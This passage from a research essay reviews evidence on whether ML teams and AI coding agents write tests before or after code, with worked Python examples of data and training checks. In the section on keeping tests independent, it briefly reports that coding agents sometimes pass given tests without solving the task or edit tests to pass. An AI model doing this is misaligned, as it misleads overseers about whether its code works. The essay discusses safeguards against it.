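| Little selection for popularity | 32% (Wang and colleagues) | 17% (*A Large-Scale Study on the Usage of Testing Patterns*); 57% (Hora and colleagues) |
| Most-starred | 77% (Ali and colleagues) | 88–95% (Hora and colleagues) |

Popular machine-learning projects appear to have tests somewhat less often than other popular projects, but the comparison is rough because the general figures are two years newer, cover many languages and may include machine-learning projects. For less popular projects, the result depends on the baseline. The 32% in Wang and colleagues is almost twice the 2017 figure, a little below the Python figure and far below the 57% in Hora and colleagues.

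A comparison within the same projects avoids most of these problems. *A Large-Scale Study of Model Integration in ML-Enabled Software Systems* found that unit tests directly called a median of 5.6% of the machine-learning functions and 6% of all functions, so developers tested their machine-learning code about as much as the rest. Teams that work with machine learning may still test all of their code less than other teams do.

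The same study found that 94% of the systems contained code to evaluate a model, while 33% had a unit test. So the evidence that machine-learning developers test differently is stronger than the evidence that they test less. They usually measure how well a model performs, but much less often write checks that can fail when somebody changes the code.

As with conventional software, it is hard to tell from a repository whether the code or its tests came first. Wang and colleagues examined 76,105 pull requests (proposed changes to a project) from projects with tests and found that only 25% changed a test file. Ali and colleagues report that around 70% of pull requests in 15 well-tested projects related to testing, but they searched for the word "testing", which a contributor might use just to describe how they tried out a change. A pull request that changes code but no tests might be a clean-up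 that existing tests already cover, or new code whose tests will be written later or not at all.

### Why public repositories may misrepresent companies

Few public machine-learning projects are built for end users. In *A Large-Scale Study of ML-Related Python Projects*, Idowu, Sens and colleagues (2024) gathered 31,066 projects with at least 50 commits each. The median project had two contributors and one star. The researchers read a random sample of 100 and classed 41% as experiments, 31% as education and 14% as systems for end users, with some projects in more than one category. A student who trains a model for a course has little reason to write tests for long-term use.

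Filtering for popularity removes most of the homework but biases the sample toward frameworks, which other programmers build on. About 47% of the 146 repositories that Cannavale and colleagues studied were general data-science and machine-learning frameworks. The developers of a framework can't know what data its users will have, so it makes sense for them to check that training runs and returns output of the right form. The company with the message router, however, has to know whether its own model sends reports of stolen accounts to the right team. The number of frameworks in the sample may partly explain the large share of smoke tests.

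A company's tests of a model may need private customer data, which it can't publish even if it releases the code. Companies could test more than public projects do, because failures cost them money and some employ professional testers. Cannavale and colleagues expect more rigorous testing in safety-critical fields such as automotive software. Companies could also test less, because they have deadlines and outsiders don't read their code.

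## What machine-learning teams in companies report, and when they test

Few companies publish their code, so most of what researchers know about testing inside them comes from surveys and interviews. These suggest that machine-learning teams choose a metric early, test their code unevenly, and often have nobody whose main job is testing. They reveal little about when teams write tests. Searches of the research literature found no study that measured whether machine-learning teams write them before or after the code, though one may exist. The claim that these teams test last, as conventional software teams do, is therefore an inference, and it is stronger for a team's code than for its models.

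### What teams reported up to 2022

Serban, van der Blom and colleagues (2020), in *Adoption and Effects of Software Engineering Best Practices in Machine Learning*, asked 313 people on machine-learning teams how fully their team followed 29 recommended practices, then ranked the practices by adoption. Measuring the model came near the top and testing the code near the bottom:

| Rank | Practice |
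|---|---|
| 1 | Express the training objective as a metric |
| 2 | Share a clear training objective within the team |
| 4 | Keep measuring the model's quality |
| 16 | Use continuous integration (merge changes often, with automatic builds and tests) |
| 22 | Run sanity checks on data from outside |
| 23 | Test the code that computes features |
| 27 | Run automated regression tests, which check that what used to work still does |

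The ranking does not show how many teams test their feature code, but the figures are probably similar to those for the sanity checks, which rank one place higher. For those checks, about 10% of respondents answered "completely" and another 24% "mostly".

The top two places don't show that teams set pass criteria before training, because the question was about having a metric, not a threshold or a date. The message router's team could choose accuracy as its metric in January, see a score of 84% in February, and only then decide that 84% is good enough.

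A slightly older study, *How does Machine Learning Change Software Development Practices?* (2019), gives a better impression of code testing. Wan, Xia and colleagues interviewed 14 people at three Chinese companies who had worked on both machine learning and conventional software. They turned the interviews into 31 statements and asked 342 practitioners, 98 of them in machine learning, how far each applied to their own product. Three-quarters of the respondents lived in China.

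The interviewees thought that machine-learning teams used automated testing tools less than other teams, but the machine-learning respondents to the survey reported using them more. The difference was small, and 39 developers of machine-learning frameworks and tools may account for much of it, since they agreed far more strongly that they used such tools than the 59 people who built applications did. The researchers found respondents by emailing 1,831 contributors to 18 top-rated repositories, including TensorFlow and PyTorch, so the survey is a poor guide to how companies test their own software.

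One developer told Wan and colleagues that the team sometimes used its own models to generate the expected results for its tests, and compared this to defining "acceptance criteria for our code". This is close to the mistake Beck warns against, of pasting a function's output into its test. A team can generate expected results this way only once it has a working model of some kind.

For *Testing Machine Learning Systems in Industry*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2022) surveyed 87 people and interviewed seven senior practitioners at well-known IT companies. The two main problems teams had when running their tests were that the parts of the system were entangled and that the model's performance could get worse from one version to the next.

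A team at Axis Communications that builds software for counting people in places such as shopping malls has a routine for catching such drops. *Exploring ML testing in practice* (Song, Borg and colleagues, 2022) reports that the team runs regression tests of different sizes every night and every week as part of continuous integration. The team scores each type of scene separately because conditions differ so much between places. Some tests cover only the algorithms, while others run on the actual hardware.

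The same team still lacked a good way to test its data. Four of the company's practitioners and four researchers searched 180 papers on machine-learning testing for ways to test a dataset, the question the group had ranked highest. They found 35 that looked relevant and kept five after a closer reading, but none fitted the team's needs perfectly. The papers all came from three earlier reviews, so the group may have missed a suitable method. If no suitable method was known, this team's untested data falls outside the testing gap, which covers only what known methods could test.

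### Who tests at AI companies now

The most recent figures come from a small survey that Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used in *AlphaEval* to motivate a benchmark for AI agents. Between December 2025 and January 2026, they questioned 27 AI product companies connected to a startup accelerator. Most already sold their product, and many had probably built it on a language model, judging by complaints about invented facts and the cost of processing text.

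| Subject | Answer | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Developers, as a side task | 19 (70.4%) |
| | Dedicated testers | 5 (18.5%) |
| | Users, after release | 3 (11.1%) |
| How the company evaluates | No explicit criteria | 7 (25.9%) |
| | A few trusted examples, which staff inspect by hand | 9 (33.3%) |
| | Structured test datasets and automatic scoring | 3 (11.1%) |
| | Trials of different versions on live users | 6 (22.2%) |

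The 70.4% figure does not measure test-last development, because developers also do the testing in TDD, and a developer with no testing colleagues could still write every test first. But when testing is a side task, it is easy to postpone if the main task is late.

Three companies tested only through users' feedback after release. The seven companies without explicit criteria cannot have set any before building their product, so at most 20 of the 27 (74%) could have done so. The true number may be much lower, because having criteria doesn't show when a company chose them. Some of the seven may also have been among the four companies still checking whether their idea worked.

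Only seven companies were highly confident that a new version of their product was better than the last. Seventeen had low confidence and two had none.

These percentages are imprecise. Even if the 27 companies were a random sample, the share that leaves testing to developers could be anywhere from about 52% to 84%. The sample wasn't random, since all the companies had ties to one accelerator and 23 of the 50 invited did not answer. Companies struggling with evaluation may have been keener to take part.

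### Why tests might come late

Bernardo, da Costa and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Integration Practices in Machine Learning Projects*, asked 155 practitioners from 47 projects what makes machine-learning code hard to test. The researchers recruited people by project, not by employer, so the answers don't describe companies alone. Most of the reasons were technical:

| Theme | Mentions |
|---|---|
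| Complexity of the tests themselves | 56 |
| Results that vary between runs or platforms | 41 |
| Dependence on data, and its quality | 31 |
| Computing time and hardware | 26 |
| Skills and organisation | 7 |

Asking what makes code hard to test encourages technical answers, but when Bernardo and colleagues asked how much of the code tests should cover, respondents also mentioned deadlines, experimentation and the low priority of testing. One said "there are more incentives to go faster" because the field is fashionable.

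Teams that are experimenting have a sensible reason to delay writing tests. Suppose the router's developers try ten ways of cleaning messages and keep the one that gives the best accuracy. If the tests for each take an hour to write, writing them first takes ten hours, nine of which go into code that the team throws away. Writing tests only for the version they keep takes one hour. However, a bug can make a good idea look bad, and the team will then drop the idea without finding the bug.

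Delaying tests becomes a problem when experimental code goes into production. For *Quality Assurance for Artificial Intelligence*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) interviewed 15 practitioners at different organisations, four of whom worked on proofs of concept. A proof of concept has to show that a technique works for a business, but does not have to meet production standards. If the company later puts that code into production, its developers have to write the tests then or go without them.

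Notebooks, which are documents that mix runnable code with its results and the author's comments, may encourage this. Data scientists often use them to explore ideas. One respondent to Bernardo and colleagues' survey complained of "lots of notebook code, lower quality, not very testable". But the researchers recorded notebooks as a testing challenge only once, so the survey offers little evidence for this explanation.

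The division of labour could have a larger effect. Another respondent wrote that AI scientists lack testing experience and that software engineers don't know enough about AI. If a data scientist writes the router's cleaning code and hands it to an engineer to make it reliable, any tests the engineer adds will come after the code, even if neither of them habitually tests last. This explanation is plausible, but the survey did not measure how often such handovers happen.

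Slow tests also make TDD impractical for some of the work. One respondent described a test that reads artificial data, reformats it, trains a model until it stops improving and then checks the model, which takes too long to run every few minutes. But slow training doesn't explain why a team would put off its unit tests, because a function that strips "Re: " from a subject line is as quick to test in a machine-learning project as in any other.

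Teams write some tests late, or never, because they don't know how. *Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (2025) found in interviews with 22 practitioners that they often lacked clear guidelines and effective tools for testing whether a system treats groups of people fairly. Muiruri, Lwakatare and colleagues (2022), in *Practices and Infrastructures for Machine Learning Systems*, interviewed people at 16 Finnish organisations and concluded that teams still needed practices and tools for testing and monitoring.

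Unclear requirements are a weaker explanation than the interviews suggest. Interviewees in Wan and colleagues' study said requirements were less certain in machine learning, but the survey found no significant difference from conventional software. It did confirm that machine-learning teams run more preliminary experiments while collecting requirements and find it harder to plan their work. A team can set a clear requirement, such as 90% accuracy, without knowing whether that is achievable. One interviewee explained that a team can't tell whether it can reach its target scores until it has trained the model.

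### Whether test-last development carries over

Machine-learning teams probably do write tests for their code last. Their data-cleaning functions and queueing software are conventional programs, and the people who write them face the same deadlines as other programmers. Experiments and handovers give them further reasons to test late. Code testing ranked low in the survey by Serban and colleagues, which is consistent with testing late but equally consistent with never writing tests. Wan and colleagues found greater use of automated testing tools, which is the strongest evidence against late testing, but a team can automate its tests and still write them last.

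"Carry over" also suggests that people test last in machine learning because they bring the habit from conventional programming. These studies don't show that. Many data scientists may never have had a habit of writing unit tests, and the work itself could still lead them to test last.

The evidence on pass criteria partly points the other way. Teams usually hold out data before training, and those in the survey by Serban and colleagues were more likely to have a metric than to follow any other practice. In the interviews by Wan and colleagues, target scores could come from business managers or from studies of users, and neither source requires a finished model. Teams therefore often have a metric and a dataset before they have a model, but how often they also have a threshold by then is unknown. Some teams, like the seven AI companies, have no explicit criteria even after they have built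 something.

A team can run preliminary experiments and still set its criterion first. Suppose the router's team trains a rough model on 500 messages, gets 80%, and then sets a target of 90% for the real model. That target counts because the team chose it before training the model that has to meet it. A target of 84% would not count if the team chose it after training the real model and seeing it score 84%.

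Holding out data is test-first in its timing, but it does not bring the main benefits that advocates of TDD claim. *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (2022) argues that machine-learning teams often confine testing to a small part of development and a fixed snapshot of data, whereas TDD runs through the whole process. It also points out that in test-driven work, engineers can see the tests and often write them. The value of a held-out set, by contrast, depends on keeping it out of training. The router's team can learn from it that the model gets 12% of messages wrong, but not what to build next, as a developer can from a failing unit test.

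A team probably writes behavioural tests after building its first model. The main evidence is still Kästner's judgement that such tests tend to come from studying wrong predictions. The order changes with the second model. If the router's team writes a test for messages in capitals in June and retrains the model in July, the test exists before the model that has to pass it. The scene tests at Axis also exist before each new version, whatever the order was at the start. A mature team could therefore work test-first on most of its models even if it wrote every behavioural test in response to a failure.

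### A study that could settle it

Researchers could answer most of this from the version histories of company repositories, which record when each change was saved, or "committed". They would also need the logs of training runs, because a model's first score often appears there and nowhere in the code. For each function, the basic measure would be

$$d = t_{\text{test}} - t_{\text{code}}$$

where $t_{\text{code}}$ is the time of the function's first commit and $t_{\text{test}}$ is the time of the first commit of a test that calls it. A positive $d$ means that the test came later. If $d$ is zero, the order is unknown.

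The other two questions need different pairs of dates. For the message router, the results would look like this:

| What the team tests | Dates to compare | Result for the router |
|---|---|---|
| Its code | First commit of a function; first commit of its test | Test-last: code by February, tests in March |
| Whether the model is acceptable | First record of the threshold; first held-out score | Test-first: January, then February |
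| One named behaviour | First commit of the test; training of the model | Test-last for February's model, test-first for July's |

Researchers would have to include functions without tests in the count. If they calculated $d$ only for tested functions, a team that wrote tests first for two functions and left fifty untested would appear to work entirely test-first. Researchers would also need to follow every function for the same length of time, say six months, so that newer functions don't count as untested only because developers have had less time to test them.

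Thresholds are harder to date than code. A team might agree on a 90% threshold in January and type it into a file in March, so a commit gives only the latest possible date for the decision. Researchers would also need to check meeting notes and task lists, or they would count some early decisions as late. They should also track every change to a threshold. If a team sets 90% in January and lowers it to 84% after seeing the score, it has abandoned its original criterion, and researchers who looked only at the first date would miss this.

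Version histories have gaps as well. Some teams combine a week's commits into one before sharing them, which erases the order of the changes, and a data scientist may never commit an early notebook. To cover these cases, some of the developers could agree to use a recording plug-in like the one Beller and colleagues built. Companies might be more willing to take part if the researchers' program ran on the company's own computers and exported only dates and anonymous labels.

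The sample should include machine-learning and conventional code from the same companies, preferably by some of the same programmers. Otherwise a late test might reflect the company's deadlines rather than machine learning. If each programmer tests both kinds of code at the same stage, that would support the idea that habits carry over. If even programmers who test conventional code first test machine-learning code late, the cause is more likely to be the machine-learning work itself.

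## When AI agents write the code and its tests

Boredom, deadlines and handovers explain late testing only where people write the code. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, people no longer write most of the code but give tasks to coding agents, AI systems that write, run and change code with little step-by-step direction. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Osmani (2026) reports in *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification* that Claude writes and reviews about 90% of the code on the team that builds Claude Code, the company's coding agent.

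These figures come from one company, which also sells the agent. For programming more widely, *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (Farrag, 2026) cites a 2025 GitHub estimate that AI suggestions made up 46% of code in the environments where it could be measured. A high share can also exaggerate the gain in useful work, because, as Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* points out, people can easily use AI to generate a lot of code of very low value. The share still matters for testing, because low-value code can also break.

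Tests take less effort with agents, since a developer who dislikes writing them can ask for them. People also know less about the code, so they have to rely more on tests for evidence that it works. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that nobody keeps a complete picture of that codebase in their head. The agent also often decides whether to write the tests before or after the code. In the Claude Code sessions that Anthropic analysed, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to build but only 20% of those about how to build it. Test order probably belongs to the second group unless the instructions mention it.

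### Tests in agents' pull requests

Haque, Ingale and Csallner (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Tests in Agentic Pull Requests*, examined 33,596 pull requests that five coding agents submitted to GitHub projects with more than 100 stars. They counted a pull request as containing tests if it added or changed a file whose name or path marked it as a test. The share of pull requests containing tests rose from 31% in January 2025 to 52% in July.

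Most of that rise came from one agent, OpenAI's Codex, which began to include tests more often. The overall share was still 32% in May, when Codex first appeared in the data and accounted for two-thirds of the pull requests. Codex included tests in 31% of its pull requests that month, 39% in June and 58% in July. If it had stayed at its May rate, the overall share in July would have been about 33%. The January figure comes from a different agent, Devin, which submitted all 412 of that month's pull requests. Devin's own share was only slightly higher in July, at 34%.

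| Agent | Pull requests in July | With tests in July | Test files first touched only in the first submission | Some test files first touched later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 9,089 | 58% | 96% | 4% |
| GitHub Copilot | 2,098 | 44% | 70% | 29% |
| Cursor | 1,029 | 23% | 64% | 34% |
| Devin | 679 | 34% | 58% | 39% |
| Claude Code | 244 | 55% | 65% | 33% |

The last two columns cover closed pull requests from all seven months that included tests. Agents usually submitted the tests together with the code. Later changes to those test files were rare for Codex (4%) and common for Devin (59%), but the researchers could not tell whether an agent or a person made them.

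None of this shows that an agent wrote a test before the code. Haque and colleagues define the first submission as everything committed before the agent opened the pull request or, for Copilot, before the request for review. By then the agent has finished a first version of the code and its tests. If the agent committed a test for the message router's `strip_reply` function before opening the pull request, the test would count as part of the first submission whether the agent wrote it before or after the function.

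The share of pull requests that include tests also depends on the kind of work. Codex included tests in 55% of its pull requests for new features and 8% of those for documentation. For every agent, pull requests with tests were larger than those without. Codex's had a median of 133 changed lines with tests and 39 without. Pull requests with tests also took longer to close for every agent except Codex. Projects merged them about as often as those without tests, except for Devin's, where they merged 44% with tests and 61% without.

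The data cover all kinds of software and do not separate out machine-learning projects. They also end in July 2025, and both the agents and how people use them have changed a great deal since.

Logs of agents' work come closer to showing whether the tests or the code came first. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) analysed six models' attempts at the same 500 problems from open-source Python projects. When an agent wrote test files, the first appeared about 40% of the way through the run on average. This does not establish the order, because an agent may spend many early steps reading code, and the study did not compare when the first test and the first edit to the program occurred.

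Many of those files were also weak as tests. On the problems it solved, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an average of 20 statements that print a value and five that check one. Printing a value helps an agent see what the code is doing, but it doesn't make a test fail when a later change breaks the code.

### Two ways of working with an agent

In the first way of working, the agent receives the tests before it writes the code:

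1. A developer turns the requirement into tests, or asks a separate agent to do it.
2. The developer runs them and confirms that they fail because the feature is missing.
3. The coding agent gets the tests and the requirement, writes the code, runs the tests and revises the code until they pass.
4. The developer runs further tests that the agent has not seen.

In the second, the agent produces both together:

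1. A developer describes the feature.
2. The agent writes the code.
3. In the same session, with that code still in its input, the agent writes tests.
4. The agent runs them. If one fails, it changes the code or the test, and then submits both.

A common compromise is to have one agent write the tests first and then the code. Catherine Wu of Anthropic described this as a frequent practice there (quoted in Willison, 2025). This order prevents the agent from copying expected values out of finished code, but the agent can still misread the requirement and build the same mistake into both the tests and the code.

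### What test-first instructions achieve

The survey by Liang and colleagues collects several experiments on tests and coding models. Some gave the model actual tests, while others only told it to follow TDD, which is a weaker intervention because the model may not do so.

| What the model received | Tasks | Success without it | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the tests | 11 security-related tasks (SALLM) | 45.5% | 41.8% |
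| All the tests | 9 security-related tasks (CWEval) | 15.6% | 40.0% |
| Instructions to use TDD | 100 changes to existing projects | 31% | 31% |
| The same, plus information on which tests a change affects | The same 100 | 31% | 29% |
| A general written TDD procedure | 14 | 21.4% | 28.6% |
| A TDD procedure for one Java framework | 10 | 80% | 70% |

The results are mixed, and the samples are tiny. The results in each of the last two rows differ by one task. With five attempts per task, the loss on SALLM is two attempts out of 55, and the gain on CWEval is 11 out of 45. The CWEval result is the strongest sign that supplying tests can help, but it comes from nine tasks and a small model.

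In the 100-task experiment, damage to existing features varied more than success did. The agents' changes broke 6.1% of the existing tests without TDD instructions, 9.9% with them, and 1.8% when the agents also learned which tests each change affected. Knowing which tests to run may therefore have helped more than being told to write tests first, although the share of tasks in which something broke did not fall in the same way.

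Even a clear gain would not show that order caused it. A test such as `strip_reply("Re: Lost parcel") == "Lost parcel"` gives the model information about the requirement, and an example in the written description could do the same. Liang and colleagues note that comparing a model with and without tests mixes the effect of this information with other effects, such as the extra attempts a model gets when revising its code. To isolate the effect of order, an experiment would have to give both groups the same examples and number of attempts.

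Models also don't always follow the tests they receive. *Do LLMs Really Follow Tests?*, one of the studies in the survey, used pairs of tests with the same inputs but different expected outputs, each matching a different rule. The model implemented either rule every time the researchers explained it in words, but when only the tests changed, it switched to the right rule in 61% of the pairs.

Asking for more tests can also make little difference. Chen and colleagues told GPT-5.2, which had rarely written test files, to write at least one for each problem. It almost always did, but it still solved 359 of the 500 problems, gaining 27 and losing 27 others. When told to write no test files, Kimi K2 Thinking solved 13 fewer problems and processed about half as much input text. The drop in solved problems could be due to chance, but the data don't rule out a real loss of up to six percentage points.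 The benchmark doesn't measure whether the tests would help whoever changes the code next.

### When the test repeats the code's mistake

Suppose the router's team asks an agent for a function that removes all reply and forwarding prefixes from the start of a subject line. The agent writes the function below and then the first test in the same session. Someone who has read only the requirement writes the second test.

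```python
def clean_subject(subject):
    return subject.removeprefix("Re: ").removeprefix("Fwd: ")

# Written with the code in view: passes
assert clean_subject("Fwd: Re: Lost parcel") == "Re: Lost parcel"

# Written from the requirement alone: fails
assert clean_subject("Fwd: Re: Lost parcel") == "Lost parcel"
```

The function checks for "Re: " first, doesn't find it at the start, removes "Fwd: " and stops, which leaves "Re: " in place. The first test asserts that this output is correct, which is the copied-output mistake Beck warns about. Both tests run every line of the function, so a coverage report would not distinguish them.

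Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how often this matters. They had five language models, mostly small ones, write solutions to short Python tasks. They kept solutions that ran but gave some wrong answers, discarded any that failed more than half of the benchmark's own tests, and selected the one with the hardest fault to find for each task. Each model then wrote tests in one of two settings. In one, the session already contained the request for code and the faulty solution as the model's own reply. In the other, a new session contained only the task description.

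A test counted as finding the fault if it failed on the faulty solution and passed on the correct one. Tests written in the sessions with the faulty code found about 14% of the faults, while tests written from the description alone found 25%. The gap appeared in all five models and ranged from 8 to 18 percentage points. Asking the models to reason step by step or to check their own tests didn't close it. On one benchmark, even tests written from deliberately vague descriptions found more faults than tests written from the description and the code together.

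The gap seems to come mainly from the tests' expected values. Neither the number of tests nor coverage explains it, and coverage was above 95% for nearly every model and setting. In many cases, tests written from the description alone triggered the faulty behaviour less frequently than the others, yet they detected more faults. Models that had seen the faulty code often chose inputs that made it fail, but then recorded the wrong answer as the expected value.

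Konstantinou and colleagues varied what the model could see, though they call the better setting "test-driven". A model that writes tests after the code, in a new session where it can't see that code, would have the same information as their test-first model. So writing tests first helps an agent mainly because no code exists yet for it to copy. The conventional debate about test order is also about how programmers plan and divide their work.

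The gap between the two settings is more informative than the absolute rates, because the researchers chose faults that were hard to find, and larger models working on whole projects may do better or worse. Still, even in the better setting, the tests missed three-quarters of the faults. Hiding the code removes one source of shared error but leaves others. For example, the model may misread an ambiguous requirement in the same way when it writes the code and when it writes the tests.

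In a machine-learning project, this problem mainly affects the data-cleaning code, the training code and the software around the model. Staff wrote the router's held-out labels, so the labels don't depend on the assumptions an agent made when it wrote the code. They lose that independence if the team also uses the agent's model to label the messages.

### Keeping the tests independent

Agents also sometimes pass the tests they are given without solving the task. The usual remedies overlap with those for shared errors. People write some tests from the requirement, keep some of them hidden from the agent, and review any change the agent makes to a test. Liang and colleagues explain that this review matters because, when a test passes only after an agent has edited it, the edit may have corrected the test or merely made it easier to pass. *Anthropic 平台工程团队全面采用 Claude 编码* (杨, 2026) reports that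 Anthropic's platform team already lets agents repair tests without human involvement, although its engineers still design the checks.

Having one agent write the code and another test it is a limited safeguard. Liang and colleagues point out that the two agents may share a model, a context or a wrong specification, in which case their agreement is poor evidence that either is right.

Osmani recommends three kinds of test that rely less on the agent's own idea of the right answer:

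- An end-to-end test follows a user's whole path through the running product. For the router, it would send a message through the customer's contact form and check which queue it reaches. Osmani would choose this kind if a team could have only one.
- A property test states a rule and uses a library to generate thousands of inputs that might break it. One such rule is that cleaning a subject line twice gives the same result as cleaning it once. `clean_subject` breaks this rule, because a second pass removes the "Re: " that the first one left, so the test finds the fault without anyone supplying the right answer.
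- A differential test runs an old and a new version on the same inputs and reports any differences. It suits a rewrite that should leave behaviour unchanged, but it also treats the old version's mistakes as correct.

Osmani gives practical reasons for these choices but doesn't measure how many faults each kind of test finds. A property test's randomly generated inputs don't depend on the agent, but the rule it checks might. An agent that misreads the requirement and has `clean_subject` remove only one prefix could write a property test for the same behavior, and the function might pass thousands of cases. Somebody still has to check the rule against the requirement, though reading one rule takes much less time than reading thousands of expected values.

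## Testing the data and the training code

A team can test its data and training code before it has a useful model, so it could write these tests first, whether people or agents write the code. Data checks need only the data, while checks of the training code need a model with random starting weights, which exists as soon as somebody has written its structure. Mistakes in either often go unnoticed because training still runs but produces a worse model, which the team may blame on the difficulty of the task.

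### Four checks on the router's data

Errors in the input data can cancel out any gain from a better training method, as Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues point out in *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (2019). Data validation means checking data automatically for such errors, often against a schema, which lists the columns the data must have and the values each may take. For the message router, four checks could look like this:

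```python
TEAMS = {"billing", "deliveries", "returns",
         "technical support", "account security"}

def check_labels(df):
    assert set(df["team"]) <= TEAMS

def check_text(df):
    assert df["text"].str.strip().str.len().between(1, 20_000).all()

def normalise(texts):
    return set(texts.str.lower().str.split().str.join(" "))

def check_overlap(train, held_out):
    assert not normalise(train["text"]) & normalise(held_out["text"])

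def check_shares(old, new):
    for team in TEAMS:
        change = (new["team"] == team).mean() - (old["team"] == team).mean()
        assert abs(change) <= 0.03, team
```

The first check fails if a label is missing or misspelt. The second fails if a message is missing, empty or implausibly long, which can happen when a damaged file runs many messages together. The third fails if the same message appears in both the training data and the held-out set, ignoring capitals and spacing. The fourth fails if any team's share of the messages has changed by more than three percentage points since the last export.

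Suppose the company moves its account-security messages, 6% of the total, to a restricted database, and the export script no longer picks them up. The training data and the held-out set both come from the export, so neither contains any of these messages. The new model gets 92% of the held-out messages right. But out of 1,000 live messages, 60 are about account security, including every report of a stolen account, and the model cannot send any of them to the right team. If it gets 92% of the other 940 right, its real accuracy is 86.5%. The first two checks pass because every remaining row is valid, but `check_shares` fails before training starts and reports which team is missing.

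In *The ML Test Score*, a checklist from Google, Breck, Cai and colleagues (2017) warn that bugs in the code that computes a model's inputs can be almost impossible to detect once they affect both the training and the test data. One Google team they interviewed discovered that a thousand-line file of this code had no tests.

`check_shares` has weaknesses too. A team that receives only 2% of the messages could vanish without failing the check, so the router also needs a rule that every team must appear. A strike by couriers could make the check fail even though the data are correct, and somebody would have to work out which it was. The check also needs an earlier export to compare with. (Comparing training data with live messages is a matter for after release.)

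The order of work also matters for data checks. Breck and colleagues describe two ways to write a schema. Engineers can calculate statistics from the training data and adjust them, or they can write down their expectations first and then compare them with the data. Breck and colleagues suggest that the second way can avoid anchoring, the tendency to accept whatever one has already seen. A schema copied from faulty data accepts the faults as correct, just as a test whose expected value comes from the code's own output accepts the code's errors.

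Checks for missing values should run before any code fills the gaps. *Deequ data quality validation for machine learning pipelines*, which describes an Amazon tool, points out that default values can unexpectedly change a model's predictions. If the router's cleaning code replaces every missing message with the word "unknown", the cleaned data will pass `check_text`.

### Leakage into the held-out set

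A held-out score is too high if information about the held-out examples has reached the model during training or influenced the choice of model. This is called leakage, and duplicates are the simplest cause. Suppose 300 of the router's 1,000 held-out messages also appear in its training data. If the model has memorised those 300 and gets 600 of the other 700 right, it scores 90%, but only 86% on messages it has not seen.

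*How to Test Machine Learning Code and Systems* (Yan, 2020) gives a short test for this, which joins the two datasets, drops duplicate rows and checks that the number of rows is unchanged. Because the test compares whole rows, it would miss a message that staff labelled "billing" in one set and "returns" in the other. `check_overlap` would find that message because it compares only the text. Neither test finds near-duplicates, such as two complaints that differ only in the order number.

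Near-duplicates can make a large difference to a model's test score. In *From Data Leak to Secret Misses*, Soltaniani and Ghafari (2026) examined a dataset for training models to find passwords and keys left in program code. Comparing the code around each item, they found that 69% of the examples had an exact copy elsewhere in the dataset. On part of this dataset, a random forest model scored 0.89 out of 1. Its score fell to 0.77 when the researchers kept only one copy of each exactly duplicated example, and to 0.65 when they tested it only on examples with no exact or near-duplicate. The strongest model fell only from 0.97 to 0.90. The test on examples without duplicates also used different training data, so leakage may not account for the whole drop.

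Removing every duplicate isn't always right. Customers send "Where is my order?" again and again, and a held-out set without such messages would no longer resemble live traffic. The router's team could instead report accuracy separately for messages that also appear in the training data and those that do not.

*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) measured the effect of other kinds of leakage on up to 2,047 tabular datasets. The study ran each analysis once correctly and once with a deliberate mistake, then compared the AUCs. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

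| Mistake | Average rise in AUC |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the data, or similar preparation, before splitting it | 0.005 at most |
| Stopping training when the test score looks best | 0.008 |
| Splitting at random when the data change over time | 0.023 |
| Choosing between models by their test scores | 0.040 |
| Reporting the best of ten random starting points | 0.045 |

The first mistake, which textbooks usually warn about, had little effect. The two largest effects come from how people use the test set, so checking the data cannot reveal them. The gain from picking the best starting point disappeared in datasets of 5,000 rows or more. Roth did not study text, so the figures may not apply to the router.

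Some leakage is visible in code. *LeakageDetector 2.0* (Truong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an editor extension that searches notebooks for three kinds of leakage: overlap between the datasets, data preparation done before the split, and repeated use of one test set. Going by Roth's figures, a team should usually deal with warnings about overlap and repeated use first.

### Training faults that raise no error

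*Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (2021) defines a silent bug as one that makes a model compute or behave wrongly without a crash, a hang or an error message. Training code is prone to such faults because of how a model learns. In each step, the code runs a batch of examples through the model, calculates the loss and works out a gradient $g$ for each weight $w$, which shows how the loss would change if that weight changed. In the simplest method, the optimizer then sets

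$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \eta g$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, a small positive number. If a programmer forgets to give the optimizer one layer's weights, that layer keeps its random starting values. The other layers still learn and partly make up for it, so the loss falls and nothing looks broken.

Amazon's system for checking the training of large language models found many such faults. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which 92% of sampled weights that should have changed in a step did not. The updates were too small for the low-precision format that stored the weights, so rounding erased them. The loss still looked normal. In another case, the training code calculated the loss without the token that ends a reply, so the model did not learn when to stop.

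### What each check of the training code can find

The easiest check is a smoke test that runs one training step on random input. Breck and colleagues found it "quite powerful" for catching common mistakes in using machine-learning libraries. It detects faults that crash the code but, by definition, not silent ones.

A shape check tests whether the output has the right dimensions. For 32 messages and five teams, the router's model should return 32 rows of five numbers. The check finds a missing output or a layer that loses messages, but not wrong numbers in the right arrangement. In one case that Wen and colleagues describe, code for loading a released model swapped the rows and columns of some weight matrices. The matrices were square, so their shape stayed the same. The loss started at 17.08 instead of 1.48, but then fell, and the run passed the checks on whole training runs.

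Checking the starting loss can reveal faults like this. An untrained router should give each of its five teams a probability of about 1/5, so its loss should start near $-\ln(1/5) \approx 1.61$.

Another check trains for a few steps on one small batch and confirms that the loss falls. It finds a learning rate of zero, or a loss that has become disconnected from the model. It can miss a serious fault, though. Suppose a bug replaces every message with blank text, and the batch contains six billing messages and four about returns. The model can still learn how common each team is. Its loss falls from 1.61 towards

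$$-(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.4\ln 0.4) \approx 0.67$$

and the check passes.

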